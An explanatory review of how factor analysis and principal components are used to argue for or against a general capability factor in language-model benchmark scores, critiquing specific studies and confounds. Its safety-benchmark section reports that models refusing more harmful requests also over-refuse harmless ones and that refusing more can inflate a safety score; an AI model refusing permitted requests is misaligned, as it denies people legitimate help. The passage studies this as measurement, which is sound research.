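Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted regressions with far more predictors than models. They had 160 benchmark scores for each of four models, the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. More than 2,000 paid annotators compared the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5, in over 11,000 single exchanges and 2,000 longer conversations.

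Schaeffer and colleagues had about 150 predictors and four models for each type of human rating. They fitted a linear regression to three models, used it to predict the fourth model's rating, and repeated this with each model held out in turn. They report that the predictions generally aligned well with the actual ratings and show this in a plot, but they don't give an overall measure of error.

Such a result is possible even though infinitely many sets of benchmark weights fit three models perfectly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads the weight over many benchmarks. If most benchmark scores rise with model size, the prediction behaves much like a weighted average of those scores.

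However, the four models belong to one family and differ mainly in size. If human ratings improve steadily with size, almost any benchmark whose scores also rise steadily with size will predict them. A useful baseline would predict the ratings from the number of parameters alone. Without it, the test can't show that the benchmarks add any information beyond model size.

The correlations in the study have the same weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues found it promising that every type of human rating correlated with some benchmark, positively or negatively. But four models have only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings will be identical or exactly reversed one time in 12. With 160 benchmarks, each type of rating would have about 13 such matches by chance.

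They also found that three dimensions account for all the variation in the table of correlations between benchmarks and human ratings, and they interpret these dimensions as a general ability and more specific ones. But with only four models, three dimensions are always enough, whatever abilities the models have, because subtracting the average leaves at most three independent directions.

Schaeffer and colleagues caution against over-interpreting the predictions, since the small sample and the assumption of linearity may limit how far they apply to other models. They also decline to draw strong conclusions about which benchmarks matter most, because they have many more weights than models. The game study has more models per weight, but its conclusions depend on interpreting individual weights.

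## How a general factor is extracted and how strong it is

In the game study, the average of a model's benchmark ranks did about as well as the fitted formulas. Principal component analysis and factor analysis measure how much of the variation among models a single score like this can account for. On tests of general ability, estimates range from about half to 85%. Published counts of the number of factors range from one to eight. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the choice of tests, models and method.

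### Principal components

Principal component analysis summarizes a score matrix in a few weighted sums. It usually begins by rescaling each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more merely because its scores are more spread out. With p benchmarks, a component is

c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₚzₚ,

where the z's are one model's rescaled scores and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The first component has the weights that make c vary as much as possible across models. The second varies as much as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

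The variance of c is wᵀRw, where R is the table of correlations between benchmarks. The weights that maximize it satisfy

Rw = λw,

which makes w an eigenvector of R and λ its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is also the component's variance. Since p rescaled benchmarks have a total variance of p, the component's share of the variation is λ/p. Multiplying a weight by √λ gives the benchmark's loading, which is its correlation with the component.

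Suppose that mathematics correlates at 0.72 with coding and 0.63 with language, and that coding correlates at 0.56 with language. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 2.28 out of a total of 3, so the first component accounts for 76% of the variation. Its loadings are 0.90 for mathematics, 0.88 for coding and 0.83 for language.

### The share follows from the correlations

There is a simple formula for the case in which every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r. Each row of R then contains a single 1 and p − 1 copies of r, so every row adds up to 1 + (p − 1)r. Equal weights therefore satisfy the eigenvector equation, with that sum as the eigenvalue, and the first component's share is

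(1 + (p − 1)r) / p.

The other eigenvalues all equal 1 − r. With equal weights, the first component is the average of the rescaled scores multiplied by a constant.

If every pair among 12 benchmarks correlates at 0.79, the first component accounts for (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or 81%, of the variance. In Zhu's leaderboard of 12 benchmarks, the first component accounted for 79.4%, which is what a correlation of 0.78 between every pair would produce. The 79.4% therefore adds very little for anyone who already knows that the benchmarks correlate at nearly 0.8.

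Real correlations are unequal, but if r is their average, the formula still gives the smallest share that the first component can have. This is because the method finds the weights that maximize that share, and equal weights would already produce the share the formula gives.

The formula can also be written as r + (1 − r)/p, so the share falls towards r as the number of benchmarks, p, grows. At a correlation of 0.5, the first component accounts for 63% of the variation with four benchmarks but 51% with forty. Shares from studies with very different numbers of benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

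### Why all the loadings are positive

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the scores behind the Capabilities Index. The first component explained about half the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. The weights are guaranteed to share a sign when all the correlations between benchmarks are positive, so the shared sign is not significant in itself.

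To see why, write the variance of a component as

wᵀRw = (sum of wᵢ²) + 2 × (sum of wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ over all pairs).

If two weights have opposite signs, their product is negative, which lowers the variance. Making every weight positive leaves the squares unchanged and turns these negative terms positive, so the variance rises. The weights that maximize the variance must therefore all have the same sign. This is a case of the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which covers any matrix with only positive entries.

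Twelve benchmarks with pairwise correlations of just 0.05 would still have a first component with all-positive loadings. It would explain 13% of the variance, compared with 8% if the benchmarks were unrelated. All-positive loadings therefore add no evidence for a general factor beyond the fact that the benchmarks all correlate positively.

The second component must have both positive and negative weights, since otherwise it could not be uncorrelated with the first. A pattern such as "good at coding but bad at mathematics" is therefore partly a product of the method. It describes how a model's scores differ from those expected at its general level, so a model at the "bad at mathematics" end may still be very good at mathematics.

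### Factor analysis

A principal component is a summary of the scores, including whatever is peculiar to each benchmark. Factor analysis instead proposes an explanation for the correlations. With one factor, the model is

zᵢⱼ = aⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where gᵢ is the general level of model i, aⱼ is benchmark j's loading, and eᵢⱼ is everything else that affects the score. The e's include both real skills that only one benchmark needs and random error. The model assumes that they are uncorrelated with g and with one another. If g has a variance of 1, then

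correlation between benchmarks j and k = aⱼaₖ,

variance of benchmark j = aⱼ² + uⱼ = 1.

A benchmark's communality, aⱼ², is the part of its variance that it shares with the other benchmarks through the factor. The remainder, uⱼ, is its uniqueness.

In the example with three benchmarks, these equations have an exact solution. The squared loading of mathematics is 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. The loadings of coding and language are 0.8 and 0.7. The factor accounts for 65% of the variation, which is the average of the squared loadings (0.81, 0.64 and 0.49). The first principal component accounts for more, 76%, because it includes some of the variation that belongs to only one benchmark.

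The gap between the general factor's share of the variance and the first component's narrows as benchmarks are added. If every pair of p benchmarks correlates at r, the factor's share is r and the component's is r + (1 − r)/p. For twelve benchmarks correlated at 0.79, the shares are 79% and 81%. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found that scores on the general factor and on the first component correlated at 0.99 across 1,232 models.

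A more important difference is that the factor model can be wrong. With three benchmarks it usually fits perfectly, because there are three loadings to match three correlations. With four benchmarks there are six correlations and only four loadings, so the correlations have to obey

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃.

Epoch AI found median correlations of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If two mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks had these correlations, the product of the two within-category correlations would be 0.79² = 0.62, and the two products of cross-category correlations would each be 0.68² = 0.46. A single factor would make all three products equal, so it can't produce these correlations, even though the first principal component has positive loadings on all four benchmarks and explains 79% of the variation.

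Adding a factor for each category solves the problem. In a bifactor model, every benchmark loads on a general factor and on a narrower group factor, and the factors are uncorrelated. Here the general factor would account for 68% of the variation, the category factors for 11%, and the individual benchmarks for the remaining 21%. These percentages are only a rough guide to real benchmarks, because they come from applying two median rank correlations to every pair.

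With several factors, the model becomes

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ,

where Λ is a table of loadings and Ψ contains the uniquenesses. *Principal axis factoring* is a common way to fit it. The researcher replaces the 1s on the diagonal of R with estimated communalities, finds the largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, and computes loadings from them. Those loadings give new communalities, and the researcher repeats the process until the numbers settle.

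Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, prefer factor analysis to principal component analysis because a principal component can depend mostly on the quirks of a single task. They compared the two methods on 13 models that people had also rated on Chatbot Arena by voting between pairs of answers. The average of eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, compared with 0.28 for the average of the component scores. However, the sign of a component is arbitrary, so an average of eight component scores means little. The plain average of the task scores did better than either, at about 0.86.

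### How many factors to keep

A table of p benchmarks has up to p components, and most of the later ones are noise. Researchers use several rules to decide how many to keep.

Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component has more variance than a single benchmark. The rule keeps too many components when there are few models. With 60 models and 44 unrelated benchmarks, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1 by chance. If one factor accounted for half of every benchmark's variance and the rest were noise, about seven eigenvalues besides that factor's would still exceed 1.

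A scree plot shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The researcher looks for the bend after which the eigenvalues level off and keeps the components before it. The bend is easy to find when one eigenvalue is very large and the rest are small, but otherwise two people may see it in different places.

Parallel analysis checks whether a component is larger than chance would produce. The researcher generates many random tables the same size as the real one and computes their eigenvalues. The usual version keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues in the same position.

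Fit indices measure how well a proposed set of factors reproduces the observed correlations. RMSEA measures misfit, and researchers usually want it below 0.06 or 0.08. CFI and TLI compare the model with one in which nothing is correlated, and should be at least 0.95. These indices matter for claims about a general factor because a one-factor model can fit badly even when one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest.

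### The early studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed how 29 models performed on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of tests. The models included versions of GPT-3 and several of its competitors. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which weighs fit against simplicity, and kept three.

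Burnell and colleagues interpreted the factors as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation. The language modelling factor consisted mainly of tests of how well a model predicts text. The fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), as they expected with so few models. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, grouped the tasks similarly.

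Burnell and colleagues concluded that capabilities are "not monolithic", but their results are compatible with a general factor. By the formula above, an average correlation of 0.56 among 27 tasks means that the first principal component accounts for at least 58% of the variation. The three factors also correlate with one another, at 0.51, 0.43 and 0.22, so a broader factor could underlie them.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, provides the better evidence for separate abilities. Tuned models scored higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50), which could not happen if both factors measured a single ability.

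Ilić's study, from the same year, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Parallel analysis suggested two factors, but Ilić kept one because the two correlated at 0.8 and the second was hard to interpret. In an analysis of 88 models on GLUE, an older set of language tests, one factor also accounted for 85% of the variation.

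The choice of tests probably contributed to that high figure. Ilić started with 60 tests and dropped those on which too many models scored no better than guessing, which left 22. Nearly all of these were MMLU subjects, which share a multiple-choice format. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, had a loading of only 0.57, compared with 0.9 or more for most MMLU subjects.

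Ilić and Gignac (2024) later used a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset of 591 models and 12 tests. All the correlations were positive and averaged 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. The 85% figure comes from the earlier preprint, not the 2024 article.

The 2024 study also shows how the rules can conflict. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but one-factor and two-factor models both fitted poorly (TLI 0.81 and 0.87). Ilić and Gignac had expected four group factors under a general one, but that model gave impossible negative variances. They settled on a bifactor model with a general factor and one group factor for knowledge and reading.

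This factor model fitted much better (TLI 0.98), but only after they let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained. They added one of these pairs because the software's output suggested it would improve the fit. The good fit therefore comes partly from adjusting the factor model to these 591 language models.

The estimated strength of the general factor also depends on the method. The first principal component of the published correlations accounts for 76% of the variation, ten percentage points more than the general factor in the bifactor model, mostly because that model assigns some of the shared variation to the knowledge and reading factor.

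Ilić and Gignac note that general factors in people typically account for 40% to 50% of the variance in test scores. They suggest that the figure for language models is higher partly because tests with hundreds of questions contain less random error. When they looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. They also warn that their tests were fairly similar and that none measured spatial ability.

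### Newer and larger samples

Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors cover 85% of the variation. They named the factors after the tasks with the largest loadings, such as "General NLU" (everyday language understanding) and "Domain QA" (questions about medicine, law and science).

The calculation above showed that Kaiser's rule could suggest eight factors in a table of this size even if there were only one. There is probably more than one, because otherwise eight components would cover only about 72% of the variation, less than they actually cover. Maimon and colleagues refitted the factors after removing 30% of the models, and found nearly the same ones each time. But the refits shared most of their models with the original, so they are weaker evidence than a new sample would be.

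Some of the eight factors are weak. On the factor for social and ethical judgment, the highest positive loading of any task is 0.38, which means the factor accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores on that task.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied parallel analysis to 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. The analysis suggested a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

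Even if the general factor accounts for 75% of the variance in a benchmark's scores, a prediction based on a model's exact level on that factor would still have a typical error of √0.25, or half a standard deviation.

Epoch AI also found a second component, which was on the borderline between real and random under parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests of working as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

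That pattern would be surprising if the second component were random noise. But many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with weighted averages of the scores of the five most similar models. If models from one developer tend to resemble each other, this method could exaggerate the differences between developers.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest comparison of factor structures. They used more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard: instruction following (IFEval), mathematics (MATH), knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), multi-step reasoning (MuSR) and a mixture of hard tasks (BBH). They repeatedly drew samples of questions, fitted six possible structures to them, and tested each structure's predictions on data left out of the fit.

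| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | AUC | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| One factor per benchmark, linked through a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| One factor per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Bifactor: general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
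| Bifactor with benchmark factors free to correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

AUC is the chance that a structure gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Hardy and colleagues preferred the ordinary bifactor model. The most flexible structure fit the data best but made much worse predictions, a sign of over-fitting. Separate, unrelated factors predicted answers almost as well as the bifactor model, so the main evidence for a general factor is how well it reproduces the correlations between benchmarks.

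The benchmark factors are less clear. When Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled questions between benchmarks, the flexible structures could still fit well. A question's benchmark therefore explains only part of the correlation left after accounting for the general factor.

The general factor rose consistently with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The factors for individual benchmarks hardly changed with size, except the one for MMLU-Pro. The factor for IFEval depended much more on how developers had tuned a model.

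Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for who had submitted them and how they had been tuned. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard, and about 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there. But only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A general factor can therefore reliably separate strong models from weak ones among thousands, but it is little help in identifying the best.

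### Why the counts differ

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Main basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | Hull method |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 1 | Several rules and judgment |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 group | Fit indices |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Kaiser's rule, 85% coverage |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
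| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | 1 general, 6 benchmark | Fit and prediction |

These counts conflict less than they seem to. Like the features in the game study's low-rank decomposition, factors are not unique, so researchers usually rotate them, replacing them with mixtures that fit equally well and are easier to interpret. With varimax, a common method, they look for a rotation in which each factor has a few large loadings and many small ones. This spreads any general factor across the others, so it no longer appears separately. Ilić avoided varimax for this reason. A list of eight rotated factors is therefore not evidence against a general one.

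The tests in the set matter too, because a narrow ability needs several tests before it can stand out. Suppose again that benchmarks correlate at 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, and that each category has m benchmarks. The eigenvalues for the differences between categories are then

0.21 + 0.11m.

This exceeds 1 only if each category has at least eight benchmarks. A study with ten benchmarks in total could easily find a single factor even if the categories were real. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, had four similar tests of text prediction, which formed their own factor.

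A wider range of models strengthens the general factor, just as it raises rank correlations. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 across all models. In a subset of models closer in general ability, with a quarter of the original variance in g but the same variation specific to each benchmark, the correlation falls to 0.48.

The best number of dimensions depends on the purpose. A researcher may keep a dimension because it improves predictions, without claiming that it is a distinct ability. BenchPress uses two dimensions for this reason.

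### Safety benchmarks

The general factor is much weaker when the benchmarks measure how models behave rather than how capable they are. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks on 134 models. They estimated each model's level on each benchmark, adjusting for question difficulty, and then ran a factor analysis on the estimates.

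One factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. Three was the smallest number with an acceptable CFI (0.97). One version of parallel analysis also supported three factors, but another supported two. RMSEA was too high whatever the number of factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use three factors but are confident only that there are at least two.

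The first factor is weak mainly because some of the correlations are negative. Models score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench when they refuse harmful requests, and these two benchmarks correlate at 0.89. Models score higher on OR-Bench-Hard when they answer harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse more of the harmful requests also tend to refuse more of the harmless ones.

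The largest factor is therefore a scale from permissive to strict, and neither end is obviously better. Truthfulness forms a second factor that is almost unrelated to strictness (a correlation of 0.01). The third factor consists of two tests: AdvBench, which also tests refusal of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, which is about health. This factor has a correlation of 0.65 with strictness.

Averaging all eight scores into one safety score would hide the conflict between the two kinds of refusal. A model could also score higher simply by refusing more often.

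### Subjects that depart from the general ranking

Even within one knowledge test, some subjects rank models quite differently from the rest. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 4,272 models on 56 MMLU subjects. The correlations between subjects ranged from 0.49 to 0.99, with a median of 0.916. If every correlation equalled the median, the first principal component would account for 92% of the variation.

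(Xie and colleagues report 37.6% for a first component, but that figure describes how the subjects differ from one another, not how the models do, so it can't be compared with the shares above.)

Xie and colleagues estimated a general ranking by finding the direction closest, on average, to the directions for individual subjects. For most subjects in psychology, history, medicine and law, the subject ranking had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the general ranking. The table shows the subjects with the lowest correlations.

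| Subject | Rank correlation with the general ranking |
|---|---|
| College mathematics | 0.442 |
| Global facts | 0.697 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.847 |
| Machine learning | 0.847 |
| High school mathematics | 0.886 |

Several of these subjects are mathematical, which suggests a separate quantitative ability. But random error probably explains part of the gap, especially for college mathematics, which has only about 100 questions with four options each. Guessing alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. In Ilić's data, the standard deviation was 5.6 points and the average score was 31%. Many models were probably guessing on most questions, and guessing can't produce a stable ranking.

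High school mathematics is harder to dismiss in this way, because it has more questions. But in Ilić and Gignac's study, a composite of mathematics tests had the highest loading on the general factor, at 0.96, which is evidence against treating mathematics as separate from general ability. Their 12 tests included several on mathematics, whereas most of MMLU's subjects depend on knowledge. A general direction computed from MMLU will therefore give more weight to knowledge, and mathematics will look more unusual than it would in a more balanced set of tests.

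The sample also limits what we can conclude from these rankings about language models in general. About 98% of the models were community-made variants, many of them versions of the same few originals, and half of those with a recorded size had around 7 billion parameters.

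## Why benchmarks can correlate without one underlying ability

A general capability factor is only one explanation for why the same models do well on many benchmarks. Newer and larger models may be better at many separate skills. Some developers may prepare their models for tests more thoroughly than others do. Benchmarks may also require overlapping sets of small skills, even if no single skill is common to all of them. Each of these could produce positive correlations and a large first principal component.

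### Larger models do better on almost everything

If making a model larger improved both its arithmetic and its ability to detect sarcasm, but for unrelated reasons, scores on the two would still correlate across models of different sizes. Researchers can check how much of a correlation comes from size by residualising the scores (subtracting the part that size predicts) and then correlating what is left.

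Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did this for 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each task, fit a scaling law, a curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, n:

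 predicted score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(log n − β))).

Here c is the score from guessing, β sets the model size at which scores start to rise, and α sets how steeply they rise. Subtracting the predicted score from the actual one gives the residual, which is how much better or worse a model does than is typical for its size. The next step is to correlate the residuals of each pair of tasks.

The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. A simple formula gives a sense of why it didn't fall further. If size explains the same share s of the variation in two tasks, and the relationship is a straight line, a correlation of r becomes

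(r − s) / (1 − s).

If two benchmarks correlate at 0.64 and model size explains 31% of the variation in each, their correlation after controlling for size is 0.48. A share of 31% is plausible as a typical value, since size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in Kearns's tasks.

Three-quarters of the average correlation therefore remained after the adjustment. But the number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale. Developers can train models of the same size on very different amounts of text, so the residuals may still contain some of the effect of scale.

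Kearns also built size into a factor model, which he calls the structured capabilities model. Each model has several capabilities, and each capability depends partly on size:

capability = w × log n + remainder,

transformed score = sum of (loading × capability) + error.

The transformation is a logit adjusted for guessing. In an ordinary factor model of the untransformed scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size.

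His own results cast doubt on this. A version with the transformed scores but no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation, rather than the size term, probably broke up the dominant factor. The model also lets its factors correlate, so a general factor could still underlie the three large ones.

The structured model did better on two indices that weigh fit against complexity. It also predicted scores on left-out tasks with a lower average squared error than principal components did (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant, and one task accounted for about 70% of it.

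People who accept a general factor can also object that size and general ability could both explain the correlations. Larger models may score higher because they are generally more able, in which case subtracting the effect of size also subtracts much of the ability. Similarly, twelve-year-olds do better than six-year-olds on almost every test, and adjusting for age removes that difference even though the older children are more capable. The adjustment is still useful for testing whether children of the same age also differ in some general way.

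Model size also doesn't fully account for the factor. It explained 47% of the variation in Kearns's dominant factor and, as Kearns notes, 25% of the variation in the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found.

### Later models do better too

Release date reflects improvements that parameter counts don't reflect, such as better data and training methods. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from February 2019 to December 2025. For the 19 models with complete scores on five of the benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed the residuals. Date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark.

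The adjustment lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71. Krakauer compares this with an average of 0.82 before the adjustment, but that figure covers eight benchmarks. For these five, a first component of 90% implies an earlier average of about 0.87, so the drop was probably larger. Zhu's adjustment for date, on a different set of models, lowered the first factor's share by a similar 14.9 percentage points.

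Much of the agreement between benchmarks therefore comes from the whole field improving steadily, but models from the same period still differ in broadly similar ways across benchmarks. As with size, the improvement may itself be an increase in general ability, so removing the trend over time can't show whether models got better at one thing or at many things together.

### The choice of models

Because correlations depend on how widely the models differ in ability, changes in the general factor over time are hard to interpret.

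Krakauer divided the models into four periods and ran a separate principal component analysis on each, using four benchmarks: MMLU, HumanEval (a coding test) and two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the average share that four unrelated benchmarks would produce with the same number of models.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Unrelated benchmarks |
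|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | about 70% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | about 50% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | about 50% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | about 60% |

Krakauer describes this as the rise and fall of a general factor. He suggests it peaked while every developer was training larger versions of similar models and weakened as developers began to specialise.

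The first and last rows are almost uninformative because with three or four models, the first component is large whatever the benchmarks measure. Krakauer acknowledges that four models can't confirm the second factor he sees in the last period. In the seven analyses with enough models for a permutation test, the first component was always significant and the second never was.

That leaves the fall from 92% to 80%, which depends on eight models in one period and seven in the next. With seven models, a correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96, which includes the earlier average of 0.90. Some other correlations in the study may come from as few as five models. With five, even a correlation of 0.82 has an interval from −0.23 to 0.99.

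A narrower range of ability could also explain the fall. In a one-factor model with equal loadings, the correlation between two benchmarks is

V / (V + U),

where V is the variance from general ability and U is the variance specific to each benchmark. A correlation of 0.90 means that V is nine times U. If the spread of general ability among models shrank to 55% of its earlier width, V would be only 2.7 times U and the correlation would be 0.73. No developer would have had to specialise. Krakauer notes that benchmarks lose their variance as models approach the maximum score, and average scores on the five-benchmark set rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods.

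When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release, keeping the earlier ones, the first component's share of the variance peaked at 95.5% and ended at 93.3%. He also emphasises that the component's weights on the five benchmarks rotated by 6.4 degrees when he added DeepSeek V3. But the weights before and after that rotation have a cosine similarity of 0.994, so they would rank most models almost identically.

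Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs between skills is weaker still. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the first component is nearly an average of the five scores, so each model's five residuals must add up to almost zero. If the residuals have equal variance across benchmarks, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25.

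How strong a general factor looks depends on which models are compared, but this dependence isn't good evidence against one. A real general factor would also produce lower correlations among models of similar ability, as the formula shows.

### Preparing for the test

A developer can raise a benchmark score by training a model on similar exercises, without using any of the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They do not consider it malpractice but show that it distorts comparisons between models. If some developers prepare their models for every popular benchmark and others prepare for none, the prepared models will do better on all of them.

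Preparation also makes it harder to argue that newer models' higher scores reflect greater ability. After the researchers adjusted for preparation, new and old models followed the same scaling law on MMLU, according to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Part of the newer models' apparent advantage at a given scale therefore came from better preparation.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by giving every model the same preparation. They took 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks that come with training questions. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, 1,464 copies in all, and then tested each copy on that benchmark's separate test questions.

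They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1, like Spearman's correlation, but its values are usually smaller.

| Measure | Models as released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
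| Average τ between NQ-Open (factual questions) and the rest | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| First component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| First component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, the average τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put 76% of model pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.76 means that they put 88% in the same order.

If shared preparation had been the main reason the rankings agreed, preparing the models equally should have reduced the agreement. Instead, uneven preparation seems to have been hiding some of it. This result supports a common factor, but it also gives reason to doubt the raw rankings, because a model's place on an ordinary leaderboard depends partly on which tests its developer prepared it for. The correlations between leaderboards therefore understate how similar the rankings would be if the models were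 equally prepared.

The experiment can't establish that the common factor is an ability, though. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and their scores on the first component rose with the amount of computation used to train them, so scale could have improved many separate skills. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and Zhang and colleagues excluded six because of anomalies during training, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. We don't know whether equal training would have the same effect on today's strongest models or on tests of long tasks.

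Testing models after equal training is useful for someone who plans to adapt a model, but someone who will use it unchanged needs an ordinary benchmark, which measures how well it does now. Equal training might, however, improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a mathematical analysis of how developers compete for benchmark rankings, proves that current benchmarks give them no stable set of strategies. It also shows that, under mild conditions, a protocol called tune-before-test has exactly one stable set, which ranks models by their underlying quality.

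### Contamination with test data

Contamination means that a model's training data include the test questions themselves. If a model has memorised the answers to one benchmark, its ranking there will agree less with its other rankings. But if its training data contain many benchmarks, it will do too well on all of them, and the scores will correlate for a reason unrelated to ability. Giving every model the same extra practice doesn't solve this, because practice can't remove answers that a model already knows.

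Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that memorised answers are not the main cause of the agreement. They collected Wikipedia, StackExchange and arXiv texts from 2025, after the release of every model in the study, and measured how well each model predicted them. After training on part of these texts, the models' rankings had an average τ of 0.74 with their benchmark rankings, almost as high as the 0.76 between benchmarks. (This comparison left out several Gemma models, because the software measured them unreliably.)

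Among models without instruction tuning, the ranking on the new texts before any extra training already agreed with the benchmark rankings after that training, with an average τ of 0.78. This is also evidence that the training did not create the agreement. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text while improving their benchmark scores.

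Contamination could still add to the correlations if the models that best predict new text also memorise the most. To measure how much it adds, researchers would need new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones.

### Many small abilities

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, proposed an alternative to Spearman's explanation for correlations between tests. He suggested that each test draws on a sample from a large set of small, independent abilities. Two tests would correlate because their samples overlap, even if no ability were common to all the tests.

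This invented example has six independent skills and four benchmarks. A model's score on each benchmark is the sum of its levels on the skills marked in that benchmark's column.

| Skill | Mathematics | Coding | Language | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating symbols | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Understanding word problems | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Imagining shapes | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Following exact instructions | | ✓ | ✓ | |
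| Planning ahead | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Guessing others' intentions | | | ✓ | ✓ |

If every skill has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 3. Any two benchmarks share exactly one skill, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/3. A one-factor model with loadings of about 0.58 fits all six correlations perfectly, and the first principal component accounts for 50% of the variation, even though no skill affects more than two benchmarks.

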